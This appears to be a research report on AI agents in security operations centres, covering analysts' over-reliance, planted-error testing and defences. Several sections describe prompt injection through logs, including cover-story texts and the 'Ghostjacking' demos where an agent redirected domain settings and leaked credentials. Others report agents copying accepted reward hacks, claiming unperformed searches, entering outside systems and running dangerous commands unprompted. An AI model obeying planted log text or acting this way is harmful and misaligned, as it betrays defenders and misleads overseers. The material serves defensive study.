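A much smaller study used real alerts. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a paper for a February 2026 workshop at the NDSS security conference, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe an agent they built for a university SOC. Two researchers who had worked there as entry-level analysts handled eight tickets, each once by hand and once with the agent. The paper reports that the agent saved about 40 per cent of the time, but the saving depended heavily on which method came first.

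| Order | Tickets | Total by hand | Total with agent | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first | 4 | 64 min | 28 min | 56% |
| Agent first | 4 | 42 min | 40 min | 4% |

Anyone who handles a ticket for the second time already knows much of the answer, so the fairest comparison is between first attempts. These averaged 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the agent. First attempts with the agent therefore still took 37 per cent less time, but the two groups contained different tickets and only four each.

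Banstola and colleagues planted no errors either, but their agent made one. An alert warned of an attempt to attack a database through a web server, and the agent called it malicious and recommended isolating the server. The researcher told it to look at the traffic, which showed a request for an image file. The file's name contained "Reverse(1)", which had set off the alert. The agent then changed its verdict to a likely false positive. Human review caught the mistake here, but the reviewer had helped to build the agent and knew its weaknesses.

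### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Much of the early evidence comes from aviation research. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes a simulated flight experiment in which 80 students kept a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

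The aid raised the overall share of correct responses from about 84% to 89%. But it failed to flag six events, and its users missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. On six other occasions, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and its users followed it 3.92 times on average.

Skitka distinguishes omission errors, in which people fail to notice something the aid missed, from commission errors, in which they follow its wrong advice. In a SOC, an analyst makes an omission error by leaving the alert for a real attack closed because the agent judged it benign, and a commission error by approving the agent's recommendation to isolate a healthy server. The students were not professionals and the tasks were simple, but the experiment shows that an aid can raise average performance while making people much worse at catching its mistakes.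 The Alliance's results therefore cannot rule out automation bias.

### An experiment with planted errors

The most direct evidence from security work comes from Microsoft's test of its own agent for sorting emails that employees report as suspicious. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 outside security analysts judged 25 emails each. Some saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation, while a control group worked without the agent.

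The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes. For example, he marked a malicious email that imitated a Microsoft 365 message as harmless and attached the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each analyst's queue contained one attack wrongly marked harmless and one harmless email wrongly marked malicious. The table shows how often analysts reached the correct verdict.

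| Email | Agent's verdict | Correct with agent | Correct without agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 54% | 83% |

When the agent wrongly cleared an attack, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for those without the agent. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, analysts accepted its verdict 54 per cent of the time, but the control group misjudged the same emails almost as often. Analysts with the agent also spent about 50 per cent longer on malicious emails than the control group. Bono concludes that they were not simply approving the agent's malicious verdicts. That is reasonable, but with just over 50 people in each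 group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points.

Analysts mostly agree with the agent when it clears an email, so Bono argues that the agent should close those emails itself and leave the rest to people. With a perfect agent, this let analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. When a fifth of the emails were malicious, they still found three times as many per minute with an agent that caught 80 per cent of attacks and was right in 80 per cent of its malicious verdicts.

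But reviewers caught 54 per cent of the wrongly cleared attacks, and would have caught none without reviewing the emails. Whether the reviews are worth the time depends on how rare such attacks are. If one cleared email in 10,000 is malicious and each review takes two minutes, analysts would spend about 330 hours for roughly an even chance of catching it. Bono's conclusion holds for an agent that misses few attacks, but the SOC then needs another way to find the ones it misses.

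### When people overrule a correct verdict

Human reviewers can also reject an agent's correct findings. In Bono's experiment, analysts dismissed 12 per cent of the attacks that the agent had correctly identified. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) shows the same effect in a mathematical model. When analysts review all of a system's alerts rather than few of them, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6 to 0.7 per cent, but the detection rate also falls, from 97.1 to 88.5 per cent. The model assumes that analysts recognise 90 per cent of real attacks, so they discard a tenth of the real attacks they review.

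This changes the cost rule for containment, which assumed that an analyst never refuses a correct proposal. Let q again be the share of wrong containments that analysts stop, C the cost of a wrong containment and D the damage during the wait. Let r be the share of correct containments that analysts refuse, and M the further damage from an attack that nobody then contains. Acting at once is better when:

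```
p > qC / (qC + D + rM)
```

For the production database, with C at $500,000 and D at $50,000, the threshold with a perfect analyst was 91 per cent. With Bono's rates (q = 0.46, r = 0.12) and an invented M of $1 million, the threshold drops to about 58 per cent. Analysts would probably examine a database more carefully than an email, so the right figure may lie between the two. Even so, a SOC that measures only the agent's mistakes will overestimate the benefit of asking a person first.

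### Why practitioners fear over-reliance

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees were seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or heads of security, and three people who test defences by attacking them. All had used language models, and most worked in Europe. They rated five risks: invented facts, bias, declining model performance, data leaks and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview.

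Practitioners worried mainly about missed attacks, whereas with older tools they had complained about false alarms. One head of security said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Practitioners blamed people more than models, saying that inexperienced analysts trust suggestions too readily, tired ones lack the energy to question them, and those under time pressure use them as a shortcut. They also said some analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. A SOC manager predicted that people would skip one review because the tool had worked well, then skip more, until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted that they did not always check the model's answers.

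These are opinions, and presenting over-reliance as one of five risks may have made people think of it more readily. But the fear matches Bono's result, where the clearest effect was on attacks that the agent had cleared as harmless.

Most participants wanted a person to check the model's output before it took effect. They also suggested approval by two people, a second model as a checker, explanations with sources, training and written guidelines. A majority wanted models to err on the side of false alarms. That would reduce misses but lengthen the queue, and participants had named time pressure as one cause of over-reliance.

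Nearly all of them recommended giving the model relevant documents from the organisation to reduce errors, but only one reported doing so. Explanations may not help much. One engineer pointed out that a model can produce a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer, as happened with Bono's borrowed explanations.

### Do junior analysts lose their skills?

One analyst in the interviews expected skills to fade, as the ability to read paper maps has, until a SOC could no longer work without its models. The obvious concern is junior analysts, who learn the job by handling routine alerts. If agents close those alerts, a trainee may reach the difficult cases without knowing what ordinary activity looks like.

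Evidence from medicine suggests that experience helps people resist wrong advice, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a fictitious AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

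People can also learn from working with a model. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested 58 people who were not professional security analysts on phishing emails or network intrusions. In the phishing test, people who started with a model's help kept improving when they worked alone. But they judged only six emails each, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

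The same study found that in the phishing test, people were more likely to follow the model's advice when it sounded certain. Across both tests, participants corrected 28 wrong answers after the model disagreed with them, and gave up eight right ones. In another 14 cases, they kept a wrong answer even though the model had given the right one. The models, Llama 2 and GPT-4, are old, but people could follow a newer model's advice more often if it sounds certain more often.

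In Bono's data, analysts with less than a year's experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than their seniors did. Bono thinks the likely reason is that juniors spend more of their working day on reported emails. If so, the skill depends on regular practice, and juniors could lose it when an agent takes over the work. This loss is plausible, but none of these studies followed analysts for months, so there is no direct evidence for it. A SOC could measure it with little effort by having analysts judge a set of old alerts without the agent every quarter and comparing the scores.

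### Judging before seeing the agent's verdict

A common suggestion is to show the evidence before the agent's verdict. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to this with 150 members of the public. Participants read witness statements in three invented criminal cases and judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty. A supposed AI also gave its assessment, which contradicted the witnesses in the last case.

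All participants read the evidence before seeing the AI's assessment, but only some had to record their own judgement before seeing it. In the last case, where the AI was wrong, 66 per cent of those who recorded a judgement first were correct, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw the AI's assessment before giving one. The benefit therefore came from making people commit to an answer, as reading the evidence first was not enough.

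Most of that benefit disappeared when people could change their minds. After seeing the wrong assessment, only 43 per cent of those who had judged first gave a correct final answer, compared with 34 per cent in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Only 25 of the 150 people fully accepted the AI's error, while 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. In a SOC, many analysts might similarly move from "malicious" to "undecided", which is dangerous if undecided cases go to the bottom of the queue instead of getting a second look.

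The method reduced accuracy when the AI was right. In the two cases where the AI's assessment was correct, 63 per cent of those who saw it first judged both correctly, compared with 35 per cent of those who had to judge alone.

A SOC can keep the benefit by saving the analyst's first verdict and sending any disagreement with the agent to another person, so that the analyst cannot change the verdict to match the agent's without anyone noticing. Each case takes a full investigation, so this method suits a few decisions with serious consequences, such as isolating a server, and a small sample of closed alerts.

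### Prompts, reasons and a second person

Many approval screens ask the analyst to confirm that they have checked the agent's work. Skitka tested a similar prompt in a second experiment with 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside the aid's recommendations. The prompt made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did telling students that they must verify every recommendation.

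Pairs made about as many errors as individuals, even though the researchers had told both members to watch for events, so requiring approval by two people may add little protection in a SOC, especially if each assumes that the other has checked. Compared with ordinary training, training about automation bias reduced wrong actions from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce the number of events people overlooked. Such training may therefore help analysts catch wrong containment proposals, which they can see, but it is unlikely to help them catch alerts that the agent has wrongly closed.

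Requiring a written reason for approval may make analysts feel more responsible, but the evidence that responsibility reduces mistakes is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that holding airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a simulator. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, perhaps because careful people tend to feel accountable. *Check the box!*, a paper about AI in hiring, cites another flight simulation in which responsibility for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias.

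None of these experiments tested requiring analysts to write a reason for approval. An analyst in a hurry could paste in the agent's summary, so a useful form would require information that the summary does not contain. In the clerk's case, that might be who confirmed the new phone with her and when. The log platform can also record whether the analyst opened the relevant records before approving.

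### Test cases with known answers

A SOC can measure how well its analysts supervise by planting errors, as Bono did. It could take an old alert about a stolen account, change the agent's verdict from "malicious" to "benign, employee travelling", and attach a convincing explanation. An analyst who accepted the false verdict would be told the same day. After 50 planted errors, the team would know its catch rate to within about 14 percentage points.

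Planted cases may also make analysts more careful. In Skitka's first experiment, people who thought the aid often gave wrong directions tended to make fewer errors. This correlation does not prove that doubt made them careful, but it seems a sensible reason to let analysts see the agent fail occasionally.

Supervisors will probably do better in tests with planted errors than in everyday work. Bono planted errors in two of every 25 verdicts, while an agent in a working SOC might wrongly clear one alert in 10,000. People who almost never find an error have little reason to keep looking, so a SOC should plant few cases and mix them into ordinary work. It must also keep the planted cases away from live systems and out of any record of past cases that agents read, because an agent could learn from a deliberately wrong verdict.

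### What 300 clean cases prove

Suppose analysts recheck 300 randomly chosen cases that the agent closed as benign, and find no errors. If the true error rate is e, the chance of this result is (1 − e) multiplied by itself 300 times. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that the sample leaves plausible:

```
(1 − e)^300 = 0.05,   which gives   e ≈ 0.01
```

The SOC can be 95 per cent confident that the agent wrongly closes no more than about one case in 100. If the agent closes 70 alerts a day, that result is still consistent with more than 250 missed attacks a year.

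If one closed case in 10,000 hides an attack, a sample of 300 would miss every such case 97 per cent of the time, so reviewers would learn very little from a clean result. Reviewers also overlook errors. The table's last column assumes that they recognise 54 per cent of wrongly closed attacks, as Bono's analysts did when they could see the agent's verdict.

| Closed cases checked, no error found | Highest plausible error rate, perfect reviewers | Highest plausible error rate, 54% of errors recognised |
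|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 54 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 540 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,400 |

Hiding the agent's verdict from reviewers should help, since Bono's control group recognised 83 per cent of the same attacks. Choosing riskier cases to review helps more. The agents in the ALERT-BENCH experiment often dismissed attacks after empty searches, so closures that follow empty searches deserve extra checks. If they make up a tenth of all closures but contain half of the missed attacks, checking one of them is five times as likely to find a missed attack as checking a closure at random. The SOC should still draw a small random sample, because a targeted sample cannot estimate the overall error rate or reveal a weakness that nobody suspected.

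### Agents that check agents

A second agent can review every closed case, which no human team has time to do. If each agent missed 5 per cent of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one attack in 400. But agents that use the same model and logs tend to fail on the same cases. In ALERT-BENCH, five methods that ran on one model all missed the same 26 of 225 attack alerts, compared with about nine if their mistakes had been unrelated. This is probably because some alerts were hard for any method and the methods shared the same weaknesses. A second agent therefore helps most when it uses a different model and runs its own searches.

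The checker's decisions can also affect how other agents behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Agents could see their teammates' earlier work in a shared record. In the main team experiment, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

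In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. The record labelled nearly every cheat as rejected, but it also showed other agents how to cheat, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat there then cheated themselves. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second.

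Behaviour also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, so the results do not show that agents in a SOC would behave this way. But a SOC could create similar conditions. If it rewards agents for closing alerts quickly, an agent might claim to have checked related accounts without searching them. If that closure passes review, other agents could find it among the past cases they consult and do the same.

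Comparing each report with the log of tool calls would reveal the missing search. The SOC should keep rejected closures where people can study them but other agents cannot read them. It should also start each investigation in a fresh session. In Vaid's experiments, after seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that started with an empty record. The rate fell to 39 per cent when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes.

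## How defenders' agents can be misled or overstep

Most error rates reported so far come from alerts that nobody had written to deceive an agent. An intruder who expects an agent to investigate can try to mislead it, because the intruder wrote much of the text it will read. In the clerk's case, the intruder chose the names of the forwarding rule and the new phone, as well as the label that identified the browser. All three can appear in records that the agent's searches return.

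File names, email bodies, web requests and attempted usernames give attackers the same opportunity. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that attackers need no help getting their text into the logs, because a SOC records hostile traffic by design. Even a request that the firewall blocks is logged.

Prompt injection means placing text in data that a model reads, so that the model treats it as an instruction. It works because the model receives its real instructions and the data, such as log records, together as text. A developer can label the records as untrusted, but the label is also just text, and the model may give it too little weight. In September 2025, the security company LevelBlue demonstrated the technique through log files in three services. Microsoft, whose service was one of the three, judged that the problem did not meet its threshold for immediate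 repair.

### Cover stories work better than commands

Pandey and Bhujang had GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, judge invented logs of attacks such as password guessing. They planted text in one field of each malicious log. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model classify an attack as benign, but false claims to speak for the security team did so 68 per cent of the time. That rate fell to 15 per cent when the prompt marked each field and told the model to treat the contents as data.

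Summaries were easier to corrupt. Text that imitated the end of the log and then added a forged conclusion succeeded 96 per cent of the time without defences, and 38 per cent of the time when the model had to choose from fixed wordings. The corrupted summaries usually left the attack out or played it down rather than calling it benign, so software that looks for the word "benign" would miss nearly all of them.

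In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested newer models on a simulated company modelled on Google's public descriptions of its systems. Fixed strings of planted instructions made Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model, wrongly close one attack, but did not make Gemini 4 wrongly close any. The strings also made flash-lite keep open three attacks that it would otherwise have closed. Canale then gave another model the attacker's role, in which it wrote text for the fields an intruder controls, saw the verdict and tried again.

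This attacker got Gemini 4 to close four of 24 attacks (17 per cent), and flash-lite to close 15 of 27 (56 per cent) within eight attempts. The successful texts described the activity as something ordinary, such as an approved repair, and contained no orders. A model can follow the instruction to treat every field as data and still believe a false explanation in one of those fields.

A real intruder would find this harder in some ways. Intruders don't see the verdict, so they have to guess it from signs such as whether an account still works. More than 80 per cent of the attempts also led the models to label the case malicious, so a failed attempt would draw attention. But flash-lite had already closed 19 of its 46 cases with no planted text, so an intruder facing that model would gain as much from its ordinary mistakes as from planting text.

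*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success rates. Attacks using planted text succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time on average across three production models. The attackers aimed to hide activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the output. Attacks that split an instruction across several log entries, to get past filters that examine one entry at a time, succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time. Combining filters, stricter prompts and output checks cut the success rate by about 90 per cent, to 8.4 per cent.

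The tests differ in their models, goals and definitions of success, so averaging their results would mean little. In all of them, defences help considerably but some attacks still succeed. This matters because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.4 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 58 per cent, though the failed attempts might reveal the attacker.

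The number of records an agent reads also affects how easily planted text can mislead it. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes 2,250 runs in which five small open models summarised logs containing text meant to make the summary name the attacker's email address as the contact for the incident. A single planted entry succeeded in 60.4 per cent of runs with ten logs and in none with 50. SOC agents narrow their searches to a few relevant records, so they may often work in the more dangerous condition. Current large models would probably resist this particular text better.

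### Agents that can run commands

A misled agent can do more damage if it can change systems as well as read about them. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) gave eight models cloud logs containing planted harmful commands, many disguised as steps from a company repair procedure. The models could request commands, but the test software intercepted each one before it ran. The table shows how often five of the models tried to run the planted command exactly as written.

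| Model | Told it may fix problems | Told to investigate only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

One sentence in the prompt protected most models, but Llama still tried to run the planted command in three out of ten trials. Removing the tool for running commands would have protected every model.

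In the same test, Microsoft's commercial filter flagged one of the 32 planted texts and Google's flagged none, although both recognised the same texts outside a log. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, raised detection from 25 to 94.5 per cent by having a model screen each input, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless log lines. But their test texts came mainly from general collections of harmful requests, which look different from a story about an approved repair. The screening also raised the median time per request from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on a single computer. At that rate, five model calls would add more than a minute to an investigation.

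At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, the start-up Tenet demonstrated an attack that used a firewall's logs. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, Cloudflare's firewall blocked a malicious web request and logged it word for word. When an analyst asked Claude Code to review the event, the agent changed the company's domain settings to point to the attacker and reported the problem as solved. The attack worked nine times out of ten.

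Tenet, which sells protection against rogue agents, ran its tests in a laboratory. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but that seems to be the share that use the products involved. A company is exposed only if it also lets an agent read those logs and change important settings.

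Direct tests on agents that run live systems are still rare. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from general-purpose agents. One direct test, summarised in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), used crafted requests to plant misleading system records, which led IT agents to compromise the server clusters they managed. Cleaning the records according to their structure blocked the attacks without harming normal work.

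### Three kinds of harm

If planted text makes an agent close a real attack as benign, the intruder gains time and the SOC sees nothing unusual. Most of the experiments measure this harm. An attacker can also get a similar result without changing the verdict, by planting documents that make a model refuse to continue. The survey of operations agents describes this attack, which slows or stops incident handling.

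An attacker may instead want to cause a false alarm so that the agent disables something important. This may not require prompt injection. Someone with an administrator's password could sign in from an unlikely country and behave suspiciously, and the agent would, with good reason, lock the administrator out. The SOC would notice quickly, but the attacker would choose a bad time for it, such as payroll day or an hour when that administrator is the only one on duty. An organisation that estimates the harm from a wrong containment based on an average day will therefore underestimate it.

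An attacker who steals an agent's credential no longer needs to mislead the agent. In another of Tenet's demonstrations, a false alert led Claude Code to run the attacker's code, which sent out cloud credentials. A thief with a response agent's credential could disable every analyst's account just before the main attack. The log platform would record these actions under the agent's name, so the analysts might lose time looking for a fault in the agent. Better models and filters may prevent the theft, but they cannot stop a thief from using a credential already stolen.

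### Overreach with no attacker involved

In September 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got into real outside systems during security tests, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that they had left the exercise. A SOC agent has a defensive task, so these cases do not show how often it would do the same. But it could face a similar choice when it traces an intruder to a supplier's machine. Telling the agent to stay within the company's systems works only if it correctly judges which systems those are. The network and the agent's permissions should therefore enforce the boundary.

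Models also overstepped, though less dramatically, in Shah's control tests, where the logs contained no planted commands. Some of these logs described incidents that had already been fixed. Llama 3.3 70B still tried to run dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in nine. No model tried to run them when told only to investigate.

Recognising an attack did not always make a model more careful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the planted text in 72 per cent of the attack trials and never tried to run the planted command, but in 19 per cent of them it tried to run a different command that Shah's software classed as dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed an obviously malicious web address from a planted command and then tried to run the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system. A SOC that tests only whether its agent notices planted text would miss both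 problems.

### What each defence costs

Limiting an agent to read-only investigation removes the most direct risks. The agent can't be tricked into disabling the wrong account, and anyone who steals its credential can only read data. Read access is still a serious risk because log platforms hold so much private data, so Tenet also recommends blocking the agent's outbound connections by default. The agent then can't look up a suspicious address on the open internet unless the SOC provides an approved service for it.

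The main drawback of having people review every alert is delay. In Canale's simulation, containment took a median of 28.7 minutes with human review and 8.9 minutes when it was automatic. Automation also reduced reviews from 76 to six a day. But it contained only 17 attacks, compared with 32 under human review, partly because the model had closed the alerts for some of the others. Two of its 16 daily actions affected harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an incident. A read-only agent avoids those wrong actions, but it can still give a false verdict.

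A SOC can also use separate models for reading and acting. OWASP guidance cited by the Emerging Evaluations Project describes one model that reads untrusted text and a more privileged one that controls the tools. If the first model passes on only a verdict and an account number, the second never receives commands planted in the text, but it also lacks details that might have stopped it from acting.

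Separating agents works only if very little passes between them. In Tenet's third demonstration, an AI agent at the error-tracking service Sentry accepted a false fix as its own conclusion and passed it to a coding agent, which ran the attacker's code. Even a one-word verdict can be wrong. When Pandey and Bhujang restricted the model to fixed labels, false claims of authority still led it to classify 33 per cent of attacks as benign.

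Narrow, short-lived permissions limit what a thief can do with an agent's credentials. Suppose the agent in the clerk's case receives a token that can suspend only her account and expires after 15 minutes. A thief who stole it could lock out one clerk, rather than the whole company, as a permanent key to 3,000 accounts would allow. The short lifetime alone offers less protection, because agents working at the pace of those in the Hugging Face intrusion could take about 80 actions in 15 minutes. However, the agent must request another token for each colleague's account it finds, and it can do nothing if the service that issues tokens is down or under attack.

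Fixed rules can limit the actions themselves. In the system that Koutidis and colleagues built, the model picks from a short list, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and names a target. Ordinary software checks the format of the target and writes the command, so the model never composes one. In a live trial, the model proposed 41 actions, all of which waited for human approval:

- It correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times.
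- It once proposed stopping a program but gave the wrong kind of target, which the format check would have rejected.
- When the alerts concerned a misused account, it proposed blocking the network address four times and never proposed disabling the account.

Koutidis and colleagues count the last result as contained, because blocking an address is a permitted action. But the intruder could come back from another address with the same password. A list of permitted actions limits the damage from a bad choice but doesn't improve the choice. The format check would also accept the address of the company's payment provider, so the SOC needs to maintain a second list of things the agent may never block.

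Similar rules can limit which alerts an agent may close. Canale's complete system sent the most serious alerts straight to people, and let the model close others only if it gave a confidence of at least 90 per cent. As a result, 102 of the 127 attacks the system detected reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The limits on closing alerts kept four attacks visible that the model would otherwise have hidden, but added 2.5 false alarms a day. The adaptive attacker hid none of the seven attacks it targeted, because each had also raised an alert that the attacker's text could not affect. That is a small sample, and in a later set of simulations the model hid four attacks without anyone misleading it.

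An hourly cap on how many systems an agent may act on limits the damage that a misled agent or a faulty update can do. But a cap of five machines would also stop the agent after five when ransomware is spreading across 200. An attacker who knows the cap could use it up with false alarms before starting the real attack. Reaching the cap should page a person at once, and the SOC can set a higher cap for mild steps such as ending sessions.

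The last control is a way to stop the agent from outside. It should cancel the agent's credentials and cut its connections without relying on the agent to cooperate, since a misled agent might keep going. Stopping an agent halfway through a response may leave some infected machines connected, so the control should keep existing containment in place and give the analyst a list of what remains to be done. It also needs strong protection, because an intruder may try to use it to switch off the defence.

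### Should conventional automation handle containment?

These limits move many of the important decisions from the agent to ordinary software. That supports the more radical suggestion that agents should investigate and leave containment to conventional playbooks. A misleading file name cannot affect a playbook that checks only a device number and a country, and engineers can test every branch of the playbook before using it. Koutidis and colleagues similarly conclude that the model belongs at the edge of a predictable system and never at its centre.

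Supporters of agents can answer that attackers exploit fixed rules too. If a rule locks any account after ten wrong passwords, anyone can lock out the finance director by entering ten. An intruder who learns the threshold can also stay just below it. In Canale's simulation, detection rules tuned to known kinds of attack found 85 per cent of those attacks, but only 22 per cent of attacks of kinds added after the tuning.

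This is good evidence against relying on fixed rules for detection, but weaker evidence for letting an agent handle containment. Canale's complete system, with Gemini 4 as the final stage, had the same weakness. It found 88 per cent of the familiar kinds of attack and 17 per cent of the new ones, because the model could assess only activity that earlier stages had turned into alerts.

For containment, a playbook's predictability probably matters more than an agent's flexibility. Testers can find the password trick in advance and decide whether to accept the risk, but they cannot try every story an intruder might tell an agent. An agent is still useful for recognising when a playbook should run, especially in cases the playbook's author did not foresee. The survey of operations agents recommends checking claims against independent measurements, and a playbook can do this before it acts.

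In the clerk's case, the agent could request a suspension, but the playbook would carry it out only if the records showed a successful sign-in from a device new to the account and the account was not on the protected list. An intruder who wanted to lock out the finance director would then need her password, because a persuasive file name would no longer be enough. However, some real attacks would not meet these conditions. If the intruder had taken over the clerk's own laptop, the device would be familiar, and the agent would have to wait for a person.
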